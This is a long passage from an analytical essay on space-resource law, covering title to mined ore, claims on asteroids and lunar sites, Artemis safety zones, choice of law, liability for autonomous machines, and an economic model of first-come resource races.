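Bankruptcy is a realistic risk, since one of the four companies NASA chose to sell it lunar soil went bankrupt before delivering any. If the company in the example files for bankruptcy in the second month of silence, section 541 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code gives its creditors a claim on its property "wherever located and by whomever held", which is broad enough to include a bag on an asteroid. The section also covers the products and offspring of that property. If the machine keeps digging after the filing, the new ore probably goes to the creditors too, which is close to accession by statute.

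On the adoption view, the official in charge of the bankruptcy would have to learn of the rock and decide to keep it. This would be hard for someone who may never have heard of the asteroid and whose predecessor's staff have left. Until the official made that decision, the rival could take the bag.

The tool view is hard to apply only if the company disappears and nobody takes over the machine. A trap can go on catching animals after its owner dies, but if there are no heirs, nobody intends to keep the animals. The same would be true of a machine that kept filling bags for a dissolved company, and accession would not settle who owned the material if the machine had no owner.

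More often, somebody will buy the machine. The sale contract should cover both the machine and whatever it has already collected, since a sale of the machine alone might not include the collected material. If the bankrupt company was from Luxembourg, the buyer would also need its own authorisation before the machine could lawfully go on mining, because the bankrupt company's authorisation cannot be transferred.

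## How much of a site or an asteroid a machine can hold

A mining machine occupies the ground it digs in. Its operator may own the ore, and no state can own the ground, but nobody else can dig there while the machine stays. States have not agreed how much ground an operator can occupy this way, or for how long. Claims from people who never sent a machine are the easiest to reject.

### The man who billed NASA

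In March 2000 Gregory Nemitz, an American, registered a claim to the asteroid Eros with an online registry run by the Archimedes Institute. The claim covered the asteroid, which is about 34 kilometres long, and all the space within 50 kilometres of its surface. NASA's NEAR Shoemaker probe landed on Eros in February 2001. Four days later Nemitz billed the agency $20 for 100 years of parking, according to White (2004) in *Nemitz vs. U.S., the First Real Property Case in United States Courts*.

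NASA's general counsel refused to pay because Nemitz had not shown any legal right to the asteroid. The lawyer noted that Congress had passed a statute allowing private claims to seabed minerals, but nothing similar for space. NASA took no position on whether the Outer Space Treaty applies to private individuals, but the State Department wrote in August 2003 that Article II of the treaty precludes private ownership of an asteroid.

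Nemitz sued that November without a lawyer. With late fees and interest, the bill had reached $1,007. He argued that a thing becomes property as soon as someone announces a claim to it, before anyone takes possession. He had also filed commercial forms in California that named him as both debtor and creditor, with Eros as the collateral. The government's lawyers compared this to pointing at a distant star and declaring it one's own.

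A federal court in Nevada dismissed Nemitz's case in April 2004, holding that neither the registry entry nor the forms had created any property right. The treaty had not given him one either. He appealed, and his claim finally failed in 2005, according to Futility Closet's *Space Rent* (2016).

The ruling is narrow, and the judge did not hold that private property in space is impossible. Ground Based Space Matters' *Parking Fees for Asteroids* (2017) points out that Nemitz had told the court he was not asking it to declare him the owner of Eros, which left the judge little to decide. The American space resources act of 2015 covers only resources that someone has obtained, so the State Department could still send the letter it sent Nemitz to another person who had merely announced a claim. The article therefore goes too far in arguing that the act made the letter moot.

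Nemitz's best argument was that investors would not pay for a mission until they had title, because nobody can occupy an asteroid without first spending a great deal on Earth. White replies that investors only need to know that the law will protect a site once their machine is working there. White's view is better, because if announcing a claim were enough to gain title, one person could claim every known asteroid, and everyone who later built a spacecraft to reach one would owe that person rent.

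### The owner of a dead rover

Richard Garriott, a video game developer, has a stronger position than Nemitz because he owns a machine on the Moon. In 1993 he paid $68,500 at Sotheby's for the Soviet Luna 21 lander and its rover, Lunokhod 2, which controllers on Earth had driven for about 40 kilometres in 1973. David reports in *Privately Owned Soviet Moon Rover Sparks Space Law Talks* that Garriott thought he could legitimately claim the ground around the rover and perhaps along its route. David writes in *Who owns the moon?* that Garriott later suggested he might also claim everything the rover's cameras had surveyed. Garriott described the claim as slightly tongue in cheek.

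The space lawyer Joanne Gabrynowicz told David that the Soviet Union acquired no lunar territory by landing a rover on the Moon, so it had none to sell.

Garriott also says that the rover is still in "active use" because telescopes on Earth bounce lasers off its mirrors to measure the distance to the Moon. This is his best point, but it applies to the mirrors, not to 40 kilometres of wheel tracks. For the mirrors to keep working, other operators must avoid covering them with dust, and the duty of due regard in Article IX could require that without giving Garriott any land.

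An operator can have good reason to keep others away from far more ground than its machine covers. In 1969 Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, an older American probe, and the lander's exhaust sandblasted the probe with lunar soil. In 2011 NASA recommended that later missions land at least 2 kilometres from the Apollo landing sites.

### An asteroid in a bag

A company that mines the Moon removes ore but leaves the ground in place. This distinction between resource and place disappears when a company encloses a small asteroid in a bag, because it takes the resource and occupies the whole place at once.

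In March, the Los Angeles company TransAstra (2026) announced a study of a mission to capture an asteroid of about 100 tons and move it into a safe orbit near Earth for study and eventual processing. The company estimates that about 260 asteroids, each up to about 20 metres across, could be accessible, and that its spacecraft could reach one in 2028 or 2029. It tested a capture bag on the International Space Station in October 2025, and in November 2026 it reported that it had inflated and closed a 10-metre version. A 100-ton asteroid of ordinary rock would fit inside that bag, since it would be roughly 5 metres across.

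A company whose spacecraft enclosed a small asteroid in a bag could easily prove possession, because it would have almost complete control of the rock. It is harder to say whether the rock would still be a "celestial body", a term that the Outer Space Treaty does not define. If it is, the company cannot own the whole asteroid, just as it cannot own a crater.

TransAstra could argue that Article II protects territory, and that an asteroid a spacecraft can tow away in a bag is not territory but something more like a fish or a lump of ore. The treaty's coverage would then depend on the size of the bag. China's Tianwen-2 probe reached the asteroid Kamoʻoalewa in July 2026, and Space Daily's *China’s Tianwen‑2 travelled roughly one billion kilometres over 400 days* (2026) gives its width as about 18 metres. Kamoʻoalewa would be too big for TransAstra's 10-metre bag but would fit in one twice as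 wide, and it would be strange if building the larger bag meant that the asteroid was no longer a celestial body.

American law doesn't settle how much a company owns when it encloses an asteroid in a bag. Congress defined an asteroid resource as one found "on or within" an asteroid, which suggests that the two are different things. A court could therefore hold that the company gains title gradually, as its equipment separates water or metal from the rock. It could also hold that the whole asteroid consists of resources, and that the company obtained them all when the bag closed. The first reading fits better with Congress's disclaimer of ownership over celestial bodies.

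This would matter if the company tried to sell the asteroid whole, or if the bag tore and the rock drifted away before processing began. Rivals would be little concern while the bag stayed shut, because the company owns the bag and cutting it open would damage the company's property.

Suppose the company keeps the asteroid and processes 100 kilograms a day, using it up in less than three years. If extraction is not appropriation, each day's extraction was lawful, and no state holds any territory at the end. A critic could answer that using up a place excludes others more completely than planting a flag there, because a state can remove the flag.

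The critic's point is stronger under Article I than under Article II, because other states have lost access to the asteroid and the chance to study it. Scientists are still debating whether Kamoʻoalewa is a fragment of the Moon, and a company that melted it down would destroy most of the evidence. States could require licence holders to give notice, survey the body and preserve samples before a machine consumes all of it. The loss of one ordinary asteroid among hundreds would then be fairly easy to accept.

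### A machine on a sunlit ridge

Good sites on the Moon are scarce. Near the south pole the Sun stays close to the horizon, so a few high ridges are lit for most of the year, while the floors of nearby craters stay dark and may hold ice. An operator would want its solar panels on a ridge and its digger in a nearby crater. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016) estimates that these ridges cover about one square kilometre in total, out of the Moon's 38 million.

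The paper's example is a solar telescope on one of these ridges, which would be fairly easy to install with existing technology. Its owner would not have to claim or extract anything, but nobody else could use the same spot, and neighbours would have to avoid disrupting the observations. The paper describes the possible result as "quasi-property". This complicates the debate for people concerned mainly about mining, because a scientific instrument could also exclude others from a site.

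The low angle of the Sun at the pole makes the problem worse. It never rises more than about 1.5 degrees above the horizon, so on level ground a mast 10 metres high would cast a shadow at least 380 metres long. A latecomer who puts such a mast in front of someone's solar panels interferes with an existing activity, which raises a problem under Article IX, but a mast that is there first harms nobody, and later arrivals have to plan around its shadow. The first operator therefore gets a practical advantage over several hundred metres of ground without claiming any of it.

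Many missions are heading for the same region near the Moon's south pole. Mehta's November 2026 article *Avoiding landgrabs on the Moon through physics and geology instead of politics* lists Chinese, Indian-Japanese, European and American missions with targets at or near 85 to 89 degrees south. One is Blue Origin's Endurance lander, which NASA planned to send to the ridge beside Shackleton crater no earlier than autumn 2026, according to Rev's transcript, *Moon Base Announcement*.

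Putting a machine on a ridge does not alone break the Outer Space Treaty, since free use must include placing equipment somewhere. The Moon Agreement allows its few parties to build stations if they use only the area the station needs and do not impede others' access. This rule is sensible, but even a modest station could take up much of a square kilometre.

### How safety zones work

Section 11 of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) lets operators use safety zones to keep other operators at a safe distance. It builds on the duties of due regard and consultation in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. A safety zone is the area where an operation, or an accident during it, "could reasonably cause harmful interference".

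Suppose Japan's space agency runs a digger that throws dust 300 metres. Japan would notify the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General of a zone around the digger, and explain the basis for its size to any signatory that asked. If Italy wanted to drive a rover through the zone, it would first notify and coordinate with Japan, perhaps by crossing on a day when the digger was idle. Japan should alter the zone if the work changed, and the zone would end when the work did.

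Under Section 11, states should use accepted science and engineering to set the size of a zone according to the operation and its surroundings. The signatories also commit to respecting free access to all areas of celestial bodies. But the section sets no maximum radius or period and doesn't say who would settle disputes. In *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies and 'harmful interference'*, Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi of the United Arab Emirates complains that the zones are poorly defined and "could be small, could be big".

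Critics object that safety zones amount to the occupation that Article II forbids. A state that draws a boundary and expects others to contact it before crossing behaves much like an owner, and the best sites would go to whoever landed first. Russia has criticised the zones at the UN. According to a report quoted by the blog The Silicon Graybeard (2026), NASA and China have not formally discussed them, and some Chinese commentators have criticised them.

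Defenders reply that giving notice is different from asking permission. A safety zone gives its holder no title and no express right to refuse entry. *Safety Zones for Lunar Activities*, a paper from the Open Lunar Foundation, treats the zones as a way to carry out the existing rule on harmful interference. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty already requires visitors to another state's lunar station to give reasonable advance notice, so that visits are safe and do not disrupt the station's work. At sea, states may set up safety zones around research installations without owning the water.

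The reply is convincing for a small zone with a physical justification but weaker for a large one. The law of the sea caps those research zones at 500 metres, a limit states agreed to by treaty, whereas most governments have not signed the Accords. Coordination could also turn into a veto. If Japan kept finding reasons to postpone Italy's crossing, its zone would keep the rover out about as effectively as ownership would.

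### Plans for a perimeter and for reactors

By late 2026, the closest thing to a declared safety zone was a plan for NASA's Moon Base. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts* (2026) reports that NASA plans to send three or four drones called MoonFall to the Moon in 2028, fly them for one lunar day (about 14 Earth days), and then park them at the corners of what it calls a "perimeter". When a reporter asked NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, whether this would be a safety zone, he did not answer directly but said that NASA wanted to respect other nations' equipment and expected the same in return. Mehta writes that NASA intends the perimeter as a safety zone, but the agency has not confirmed this.

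The base may eventually spread over hundreds of square miles, according to PBS's *NASA shares plans to construct moon base*. Even 200 square miles (about 520 square kilometres) would be a square 23 kilometres on each side. A single zone of that size would be hard to justify under Section 11, because a parked drone that can no longer fly interferes with almost nothing and the base's first landers would use only a tiny part of the area. Smaller zones around working equipment would fit the text much better.

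The Artemis Accords describe safety zones as temporary, but a permanent base could keep renewing them. Carlos Garcia-Galán, who runs the Moon Base programme, looks forward to announcing that "we're permanently here and we're not giving it up", though he may have meant the American presence rather than the ground.

The operator of a nuclear reactor would have a better reason to keep visitors away, because of the radiation. According to Scientific American, NASA's plan includes a 20-kilowatt reactor and a permanent nuclear-powered outpost by 2036, and China and Russia plan a reactor of their own. In 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting head, warned that the first country to install one could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hamper the American base. Other governments could have the same worry about an American reactor. A zone with a radius of one kilometre would cover about three square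 kilometres, or three times the area of all the near-permanently lit peaks.

A reactor also stays radioactive after it shuts down, so a zone that ended with the operation would end too early. Cerezo (2026), in *Reactors on the Moon, Rules Still on Earth*, notes that the current rules on lunar reactors are non-binding and do not cover decommissioning, and proposes a notification system within COPUOS.

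### Presence without people

Holding land used to take a lot of time and work. Under the American Homestead Act of 1862, settlers had to live on the land, build a home and farm for five years before they could own it. A crew on the Moon would need air, food and a way home, so a government would be unlikely to leave people on a ridge just to stop others from using it.

Once a robot has landed, it can stay for years at little cost. Lunokhod 2 stopped working in 1973, but its mirrors are still useful because they need no power. The MoonFall drones should be able to contact Earth each lunar day even after they can no longer fly. An operator could leave similar machines on several of the best ridges and do little there. If the law required activity, the operator could program each robot to move its arm once a month.

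Presence is therefore poor evidence that anyone needs a site. American mining law requires more. White explains that under the General Mining Law of 1872, a miner had to discover a valuable deposit, mark out and record the claim, and do at least $100 of work on it every year. Courts made some allowance for uranium, which often lies deep underground. In a 1958 case, Nevada's supreme court upheld the claim of the first prospector to check on the ground with a Geiger counter, even though government aircraft had already detected signs of uranium.

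A similar rule for the Moon would give nothing to a company that had only mapped a crater from orbit, but it could give temporary protection to the first operator whose robot confirmed ice by drilling. White thinks states could protect their companies' tenure at such sites without claiming territory, as the American seabed statute does. Other governments would be more likely to accept this if the protection depended on results, such as tonnes extracted, power supplied or data published, rather than on a fixed sum like $100 a year, which invites token work.

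Protection could also have a time limit, like the Hague group's proposed priority rights. A single limit would fit some machines poorly, because a digger might empty its patch in a year, while a solar telescope might need to watch the Sun through a full activity cycle of about 11 years. A short term, renewable only if the machine had produced something, would suit both.

The size of a protected area could depend on what the machine does rather than on the value of the ground. The Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Radius Framework* proposes dividing an operational area into three rings, which would show where operators need to cooperate and help them resolve overlaps before they cause conflict.

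Registers have a modest but useful role. Nemitz's entry for Eros gave him no title, but an entry backed by a working machine would show others where not to land. If operators had to report results to keep their entries, the register would also show which sites had become free. For example, a telescope on a lit ridge would lose its protection when it stopped sending data. It would still belong to its owner, though, and somebody would have to move it before anyone else could use the spot.

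## Which state answers for the machine and which courts protect its owner

A register can warn other operators where not to land, but a company that has lost its ore needs a court that can order someone to return it or pay for it. The Moon has no courts, so the company would have to sue on Earth and prove that it owned the ore. The judge would have to decide which country's property law applied.

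Most of the proof would come from the machine. NASA's 2020 contracts required a photograph and a location, and a court would probably also want the time, the weight and a log of what the machine did before it sealed the container. A laboratory could compare disputed ore with samples from the company's pit, but two firms digging in the same crater might bring up nearly identical soil. A rival could also argue that the company had altered the log, so the company should send a copy to its regulator or another outsider whenever the machine seals a container.

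### Whose property law applies

Courts normally decide who owns a movable thing under the law of the place where it was when title supposedly arose. EAPIL's *Mills on PIL and Property in Outer Space* (2026), a notice of a chapter by the London law professor Alex Mills, explains that this rule keeps title secure when goods cross borders. The rule fails in space because space has no territorial law. Hobe and Popova note that national jurisdiction there extends only to space objects and persons, so it does not obviously cover extracted ice.

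One substitute is the law of the state that registered the machine, because Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives that state jurisdiction over it. Ships at sea are a precedent, since courts often apply the law of a ship's flag. But *Private International Law (Conflict of Law Rules) for Human Presence* (Kozuka and Masuda, 2014) shows that the comparison is weak. A ship has the nationality of its flag state, but registration gives a spacecraft no nationality. Only a launching state can register a spacecraft, and the registration cannot move to another country when the owner sells the spacecraft. The registers also exist to identify launching states, not to record ownership.

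Suppose a Luxembourg company buys a used digger that Japan registered. Japan's space resources act gives title to ice mined under a plan that the Japanese government has approved, and the company has no such plan. It would have to rely on Japan's general property law instead, even though it had done everything its own government asked.

Applying the law of the authorising state would avoid this problem. For collisions, Kozuka and Masuda favour the law of the country where the current operator is located, since that country licenses and supervises the operator. They suggest a similar rule for lenders' claims on satellites. They do not discuss ore, but their reasoning carries over fairly well. Investors could also look up the relevant law before launch. But a company could choose its home country for its generous property law, and if companies from two countries claimed the same ice, two different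 laws would apply.

A judge could instead apply the law of the court's own country. This always produces an answer, but it depends on who sues first and where. Claims for damage raise the same difficulty, and *Torts in outer space* (Dominelli, 2025) proposes new tests for choosing the law after satellite collisions.

The authorising state's law is probably the best choice for deciding whether a company gained title, as long as other states agree to recognise the result. The Hague Building Blocks call for such recognition. Without it, a judge in a country that rejects private title could refuse to apply the authorising state's law.

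### Two firms and one stockpile

Suppose an American firm's robot collects ice and metal-rich ore on the Moon and stores them in sealed containers. A Russian firm's robot opens the containers and takes the contents, but leaves the containers because Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to return each other's launched objects. Each firm has a licence from its own government. The United States recognises title to extracted material, while Russia accepts that extraction is lawful but denies that it creates ownership.

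An American court would probably find that the American firm had "obtained" the material and therefore owned it, unless the mission had breached the United States' international obligations. But the court might not have jurisdiction over a Russian firm that did no business in the United States. Even if the court had jurisdiction, the two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, so the American firm could collect little unless the Russian firm had property in a country that would enforce the judgment.

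A Russian court that followed its government's view would reject any claim based on title. The American firm would do better to argue that the Russian firm had interfered with its lawful use of the Moon, which Russia says the treaty protects. It might then recover the cost of the digging, but probably not the market price of the ice.

A court in a third country, such as England, would find that the machines' registrations and licences point to American law for the robot that dug the ice and Russian law for the robot that took it. If the judge applied English law instead, the American firm would have a good chance of winning, because English courts, like the Minnesota court in the case of the logs, protect an earlier possessor against a taker with no better right. They did so for a boy who had found a jewel in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). The judge might never have to decide whether anyone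 can own lunar ice outright.

### Selling the ore on Earth and in orbit

If the Russian firm brings the metal-rich ore back to Earth and sells it to a refinery, the usual rule applies to the sale because the ore is in a country again. In *Winkworth v Christie's* (1980), thieves took works of art from a house in England and sold them in Italy to a buyer who later sent them to London for auction. The English court held that Italian law governed the sale. Italian law can give a good-faith buyer ownership even of stolen goods.

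An Italian refinery might therefore keep the ore even if the American firm had owned it. But the refinery would have to show that it bought the ore in good faith, which would be difficult if the theft had been in the news and only a handful of firms could have supplied the ore. In the United States, a thief generally cannot pass on good title, so the American firm would probably win. A Russian refinery would probably keep the ore, although in Russia's view the seller did not own it.

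The ice is harder to recover. Suppose the Russian firm turns it into fuel and sells the fuel to a satellite operator in orbit. The fuel never enters a country, and once the operator burns it, the American firm can only claim money.

Stopping the operator before then would be difficult. Kozuka (2005), in *Private Law Rules for the Commercial Activities in Space*, points out that a bailiff cannot seize a satellite and probably could not run its control station. A seller delivers a satellite by handing over the control codes, which the buyer then changes. A court with power over the operator's staff could order them to surrender the codes or leave the fuel alone. Kozuka also proposes a register of ownership in which courts could record a creditor's claim, which would then bind later buyers of the satellite. Such a register would suit satellites better than fuel, which may be gone within days.

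| Buyer | Law the court would probably apply | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery in the United States | American | The American firm |
| Refinery in Italy | Italian | The refinery, if it bought in good faith |
| Refinery in Russia | Russian | The refinery |
| American satellite operator | American | The American firm, which would receive money |
| Russian satellite operator | Russian | The operator |

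Some economists are less worried about the lack of courts. *Celestial Anarchy* argues that private enforcement can sustain property rights in space, as it sometimes has on Earth in places where no state enforced them. Launch companies and insurers could, for example, refuse to deal with a firm that took other people's ore. This would work well against a firm that needed their services, but not against one whose government supplied its rockets and bought the fuel it produced.

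### Arbitration between firms

Firms that expect to work near each other can agree in advance to send disputes to private arbitrators. Kozuka and Masuda note that space disputes already go to arbitration more often than to court, and that arbitrators usually give the parties more freedom to choose which law applies. In 2011 the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague adopted special rules for space disputes, which both states and companies can use. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and Russia, must generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. An award would therefore be much more useful against the Russian firm than an American judgment would be.

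Arbitration requires consent, and a firm that takes another's ore has usually not agreed to arbitrate with the owner. An award also binds only the parties, but an owner needs a right that holds against everyone. Courts may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their country's public policy, and a Russian court might do so if an award recognised private ownership of lunar ice.

A firm that wins in arbitration can still wait years for its money. In 2015 arbitrators ordered Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, to pay the company Devas $562.5 million for cancelling a satellite contract. Indian courts later set the award aside. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court sent the case back for more argument on whether American courts had jurisdiction over Antrix.

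Governments could partly solve the consent problem by requiring every licensed miner to join a common arbitration agreement. The July 2025 UN draft from Freeland and Ahmed leaves dispute settlement for later.

### Supervising a machine that acts first

A government that licenses a mining robot has to supervise it, even when a report from the robot takes 20 minutes to arrive. A rover that leaves its permitted area at 4 centimetres a second will travel almost 100 metres before its report reaches Earth and a stop command comes back. If "continuing supervision" in Article VI required a state to approve each act, no state could license such a machine.

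Martin and Freeland argue that the duty still applies when AI agents carry out the activity, and that people will need to intervene after the initial programming. This is compatible with a long delay, because the treaty requires supervision to be continuing but not instantaneous. A state could reasonably meet the duty by approving the limits within which the software may choose, checking what the machine does, and keeping the power to change or end the mission.

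States have not agreed how strict this duty should be. Under the July 2025 draft, they would "continuously supervise" private activities to ensure that the principles are met. Bracketed wording would have them "take all necessary measures to" do so, which would make it easier for a state to argue that it had done enough when something went wrong.

A licence could set a boundary, a maximum tonnage and a minimum distance from other operators' equipment, and require the machine to record why it chose each site. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires that AI systems it classes as high-risk keep automatic logs and allow people to interrupt them. Both requirements would also make sense for a lunar mining machine, though the Act was not written with one in mind.

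A stop command is too slow to be the only safeguard. The machine should also halt by itself if it reaches a limit or receives no signal from Earth for, say, a week. This rule could prevent a machine with a broken radio from filling bags for months. But halting is not always safe, since a spacecraft that stops steering near an asteroid may hit it. The licence should therefore specify how the machine makes itself safe at each stage of the mission, such as by withdrawing the drill or moving to a higher orbit.

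Japan's guidelines for licensing spacecraft that service other satellites or remove debris are a model for machines that work close to other people's equipment. Japan's delegate Nobuyuki Kikuchi described them at IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium* (2026). They set detailed safety and security requirements and make information about the missions public. Insurers may demand similar safeguards from miners. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* warns that insurers may charge very high premiums for highly autonomous missions, or refuse to cover them, while it remains unclear what counts as fault.

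### Fault when no person decided

The 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, usually called the Liability Convention, has two standards. A launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, even if no one was at fault. For damage elsewhere, it must pay only if it or "persons for whom it is responsible" were at fault, according to Article III as given in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

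Article III of the Liability Convention covers damage to another state's space object and to persons or property "on board". That includes ore in a robot's tank but not a loose heap beside the robot. If a rival's machine scattered the heap, the owner's government might have to rely on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty instead. As *Outer Space Liability for Damages* observes, that article establishes liability without explicitly requiring fault.

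Only states can claim under the convention, so a company needs its government to claim on its behalf. The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for. Canada did not have to prove fault, because the debris fell on land. When an American and a Russian satellite collided in orbit in 2009, neither government brought a claim, so the collision did not clarify the fault standard.

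Autonomous software makes fault harder to establish. In *Autonomizing Outer Space* (2025), the lawyer Alex Li worries that a state could direct an autonomous mission and then avoid liability by arguing that it had breached no standard of care. Taylor Wessing raises a similar problem with operators, who could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the software learned to do.

This defence should often fail. Software is not a "person" under Article III, but people choose it, test it and decide how much freedom to give it. An operator that sends an unpredictable machine to work beside someone else's solar panels without a distance limit is at fault for that decision, even if it did not foresee the exact movement that broke the panels. The case is harder when a well-tested machine stays within sensible limits and still causes harm. Under Article III, the victim would probably bear the loss,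 as it would if a sound component failed without warning.

Li proposes standards of care specifically for AI systems. At the 2026 symposium, Guoyu Wang of the Beijing Institute of Technology pointed out that no rule determines which of two spacecraft must give way when they may collide, and argued that right-of-way principles would supply more specific standards for judging fault. Similar rules for lunar machines would let a court find that a rover should have yielded to a stationary drill without having to work out what any person or software intended.

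Li also wants to widen the definition of a launching state, which now covers a state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If a Luxembourg digger leaves from Florida, the United States is a launching state even if no American controls the digger afterwards. A state whose company supplied the faulty software may not be one. Tricco, Almenar and colleagues ask in *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective* whether the software developer's state should be the one at fault, but they leave the question open.

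A wider definition would let victims claim from more states, but it could also make a country liable for a mission it had no power to stop. Making the authorising state liable would be fairer, since that state can set the machine's limits. Victims could also sue the company, because the convention does not rule out private lawsuits. Kozuka notes that such a suit might recover purely financial losses, which the convention excludes.

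### Machines built from lunar metal

All these rules are less certain for a machine that was never launched. Suppose a robot from Earth smelts lunar metal and builds a second digger. Article VIII protects ownership of launched objects, including objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body". On a narrow reading, an object constructed on the Moon counts only if its parts came from Earth, so the second digger is not covered. On a wider reading, the drafters added "constructed" to cover anything a mission builds.

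The wider reading is more practical, but the grammar favours the narrow one. The first locally made diggers will probably contain electronics from Earth, and Article VIII protects ownership of those as component parts. It would be odd if a rival had to return the circuit board but could keep the digger. Under ordinary property law, a company that owned the metal would probably also own the frame it made from that metal, but a state that denied the company's title to the metal could deny its title to the frame as well.

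The Hague group's preparatory text, Leiden University's *Draft building blocks*, avoids this ambiguity by defining a space object as one launched "from Earth" and a space product as something made in space wholly or partly from space resources. The second digger would be a space product. The company could own it under the Hague proposals, but rules that apply only to space objects would not cover it.

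The rules on registration and liability have the same gap. The 1975 Registration Convention requires a launching state to register objects launched into Earth orbit or beyond, but a digger built on the Moon by a robot has no obvious launching state. If the digger damaged another operator's drill, that operator's government could argue that the digger was an extension of the robot that built it, but the Liability Convention has no such rule. The Moon Agreement handles this better, but only for its few parties, which keep jurisdiction over their vehicles and equipment on the Moon even if they were never launched.

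State responsibility is more secure. Article VI covers national "activities", so a state that licensed the first robot still has to supervise what the company does with the second. The state could require the company to report each new machine, give it an identifying mark and insure it. Other states would then know whom to contact, even without an entry in the international register.

The July 2025 UN draft lists the registration of objects "constructed in outer space using space resources" among the subjects states might consider later. States have not agreed to include the list. The proposal also refers to "human-made objects", and it is unclear whether that would include a digger that another robot designed and built without human help.

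## What a first-come rule does when AI runs the extraction

A rule that gives unowned resources to whoever takes them first encourages people to rush. Economists have worried about this since the 1960s, because rivals trying to be first can spend as much as the resource is worth. AI could increase this waste by making it cheaper for everyone to compete. It could also cut one operator's costs so far that nobody else can compete. Little would then be wasted, but a single company or country might take almost everything.

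### The price of being early

Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, explains the waste with an example adapted from the economist Yoram Barzel. Farmers in the East can earn 200 a year from their labour and equipment. An empty plot in the West would earn them less now, but its yield rises by 10 a year and will reach 200 in, say, 2040. Ideally nobody would move before then. But whoever holds the plot in 2040 gets all the growth that follows, so a farmer would move in 2039 and accept 190 for a year. A neighbour who foresees this would move in 2038 for 180. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the move keeps getting earlier until somebody goes in 2030, when the losses before 2040 cancel out all the gains after it.

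Haddock accepts that the law sometimes has to reward people for finding things that others cannot yet describe, as it does with patents. Nobody could have auctioned the radio spectrum in the 1700s, for example. But he thinks a first-come rule is "particularly wasteful" for resources that people can already identify, such as the Moon's surface. Lunar ice falls in between, since mission planners know roughly where to look but not how much they will find.

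### The race in numbers

Lueck puts the race into algebra. Suppose that claiming a site costs C, paid once. The site could yield R a year at present, and that yield grows at a rate g whether or not anyone has claimed the site. Investors discount future income at a rate r, which is higher than g. A claim made in year t is then worth, in today's money:

V(t) = R e^(−(r−g)t) / (r−g) − C e^(−rt)

The first part is the value of everything the site yields from year t onwards, and the second is the cost of claiming it. Waiting another year means losing that year's yield but saving a year's interest on C. A claimant with no rivals should therefore wait until the yield equals the interest, which happens at:

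t* = ln(rC/R) / g

Rivals with equal costs cannot wait that long. As long as the claim is worth anything, one of them can gain by going slightly earlier than the others. The claim date stops moving forward only when V falls to zero:

t = ln((r−g)C/R) / g

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lunar site costs $10 billion to claim and could yield $0.2 billion a year now, with r at 8 per cent and g at 4 per cent. The best date to claim it is year 35, when the yield has reached $0.8 billion, and the claim is worth $0.625 billion today. In a race, somebody claims the site in year 17 and gets the same ore, but the claim is worth nothing because they spent the $10 billion about 17 years too soon.

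Suppose one firm can claim the site for $5 billion while its rivals still need $10 billion. The rivals cannot break even before year 17, which is also the best date for the lower-cost firm. It claims the site just ahead of them, gains $1.25 billion and wastes nothing. A smaller cost advantage helps less. With costs of $8 billion, the firm would prefer to wait until year 29 but has to claim the site in year 17 to beat its rivals, so it gains $0.5 billion instead of $0.78 billion.

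Having one firm so far ahead is good if waste is the only concern, but bad for governments that hope their own companies will get a share.

The model assumes that someone can claim a whole site, which no space law openly allows. If operators own only what they dig up, they compete for each load instead, and the waste comes from using too many machines and digging too fast. Haddock describes this in oil fields with several owners, who drill too many wells and pump too quickly because each owns only the oil they bring to the surface. Two companies mining the same ice deposit would have the same incentive.

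A lunar operator might face both kinds of race. Nelson and Schuman argue that the Outer Space Treaty prohibits legal claims but in practice permits exclusive use, partly because each state keeps jurisdiction over its own equipment. They warn that the Moon could become the "province of whoever gets there first". An operator who puts a machine on the only good ridge controls nearly the whole site, even though it would never legally claim it.

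### What real rushes were like

The Oklahoma land rushes, in which thousands of people raced to claim farms, support the model fairly well. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* examines more than 73,000 homestead claims and finds that people raced faster when the land was better or when racing cost less. Settlers therefore used up at least some of the saving from cheaper racing by going faster.

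American water rights are a counterexample. Under the rule of prior appropriation, the first person to divert water from a river gained a lasting right to it. According to *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, early claimants had more sites to choose from but knew equally little about which were best, and each new claim gave those who had waited better information. The paper finds no reason for such a rush to waste the value of the water, as long as searching revealed what a site was like and others recognised the claims.

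Later arrivals could learn from the first drilling on the Moon in much the same way, if the operators publish their results. But the water claimants all started out equally ignorant. A company whose AI was much better at finding ice in survey data would know more than its rivals from the start and have little reason to share that knowledge.

### When AI cuts the cost

AI can lower C by designing equipment, testing software and replacing the people who now plan each day's work. In the example, every halving of a firm's cost brings its best date forward by about 17 years (ln 2 divided by g). The effect on the gain depends on who gets the saving.

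| Cost of claiming the site | Year of the claim | Worth today to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, with only one possible claimant | 35 | $0.625 billion |
| $10 billion for every rival | 17 | Nothing |
| $5 billion for one firm, $10 billion for the rest | 17 | $1.25 billion |
| $5 billion for every rival | Now | Nothing |
| $2.5 billion for one firm, $5 billion for the rest | Now | $2.5 billion |

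If every company can buy the same AI system, companies start racing for sites sooner, and the earlier start uses up the saving. If one company has a much better system and keeps it to itself, or a government stops its companies from selling such systems abroad, the leader can take the site when it suits it best. It would win later sites for the same reason. The cost advantage therefore matters more than the speed of any particular machine, and nothing in a first-come rule stops one operator from winning every time.

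This is only a model, and some real rivals stay in despite higher costs. Governments pay for missions that lose money, and would probably pay more if another country were about to take the last good ridge. That would preserve some competition but increase waste.

### Machines that build machines

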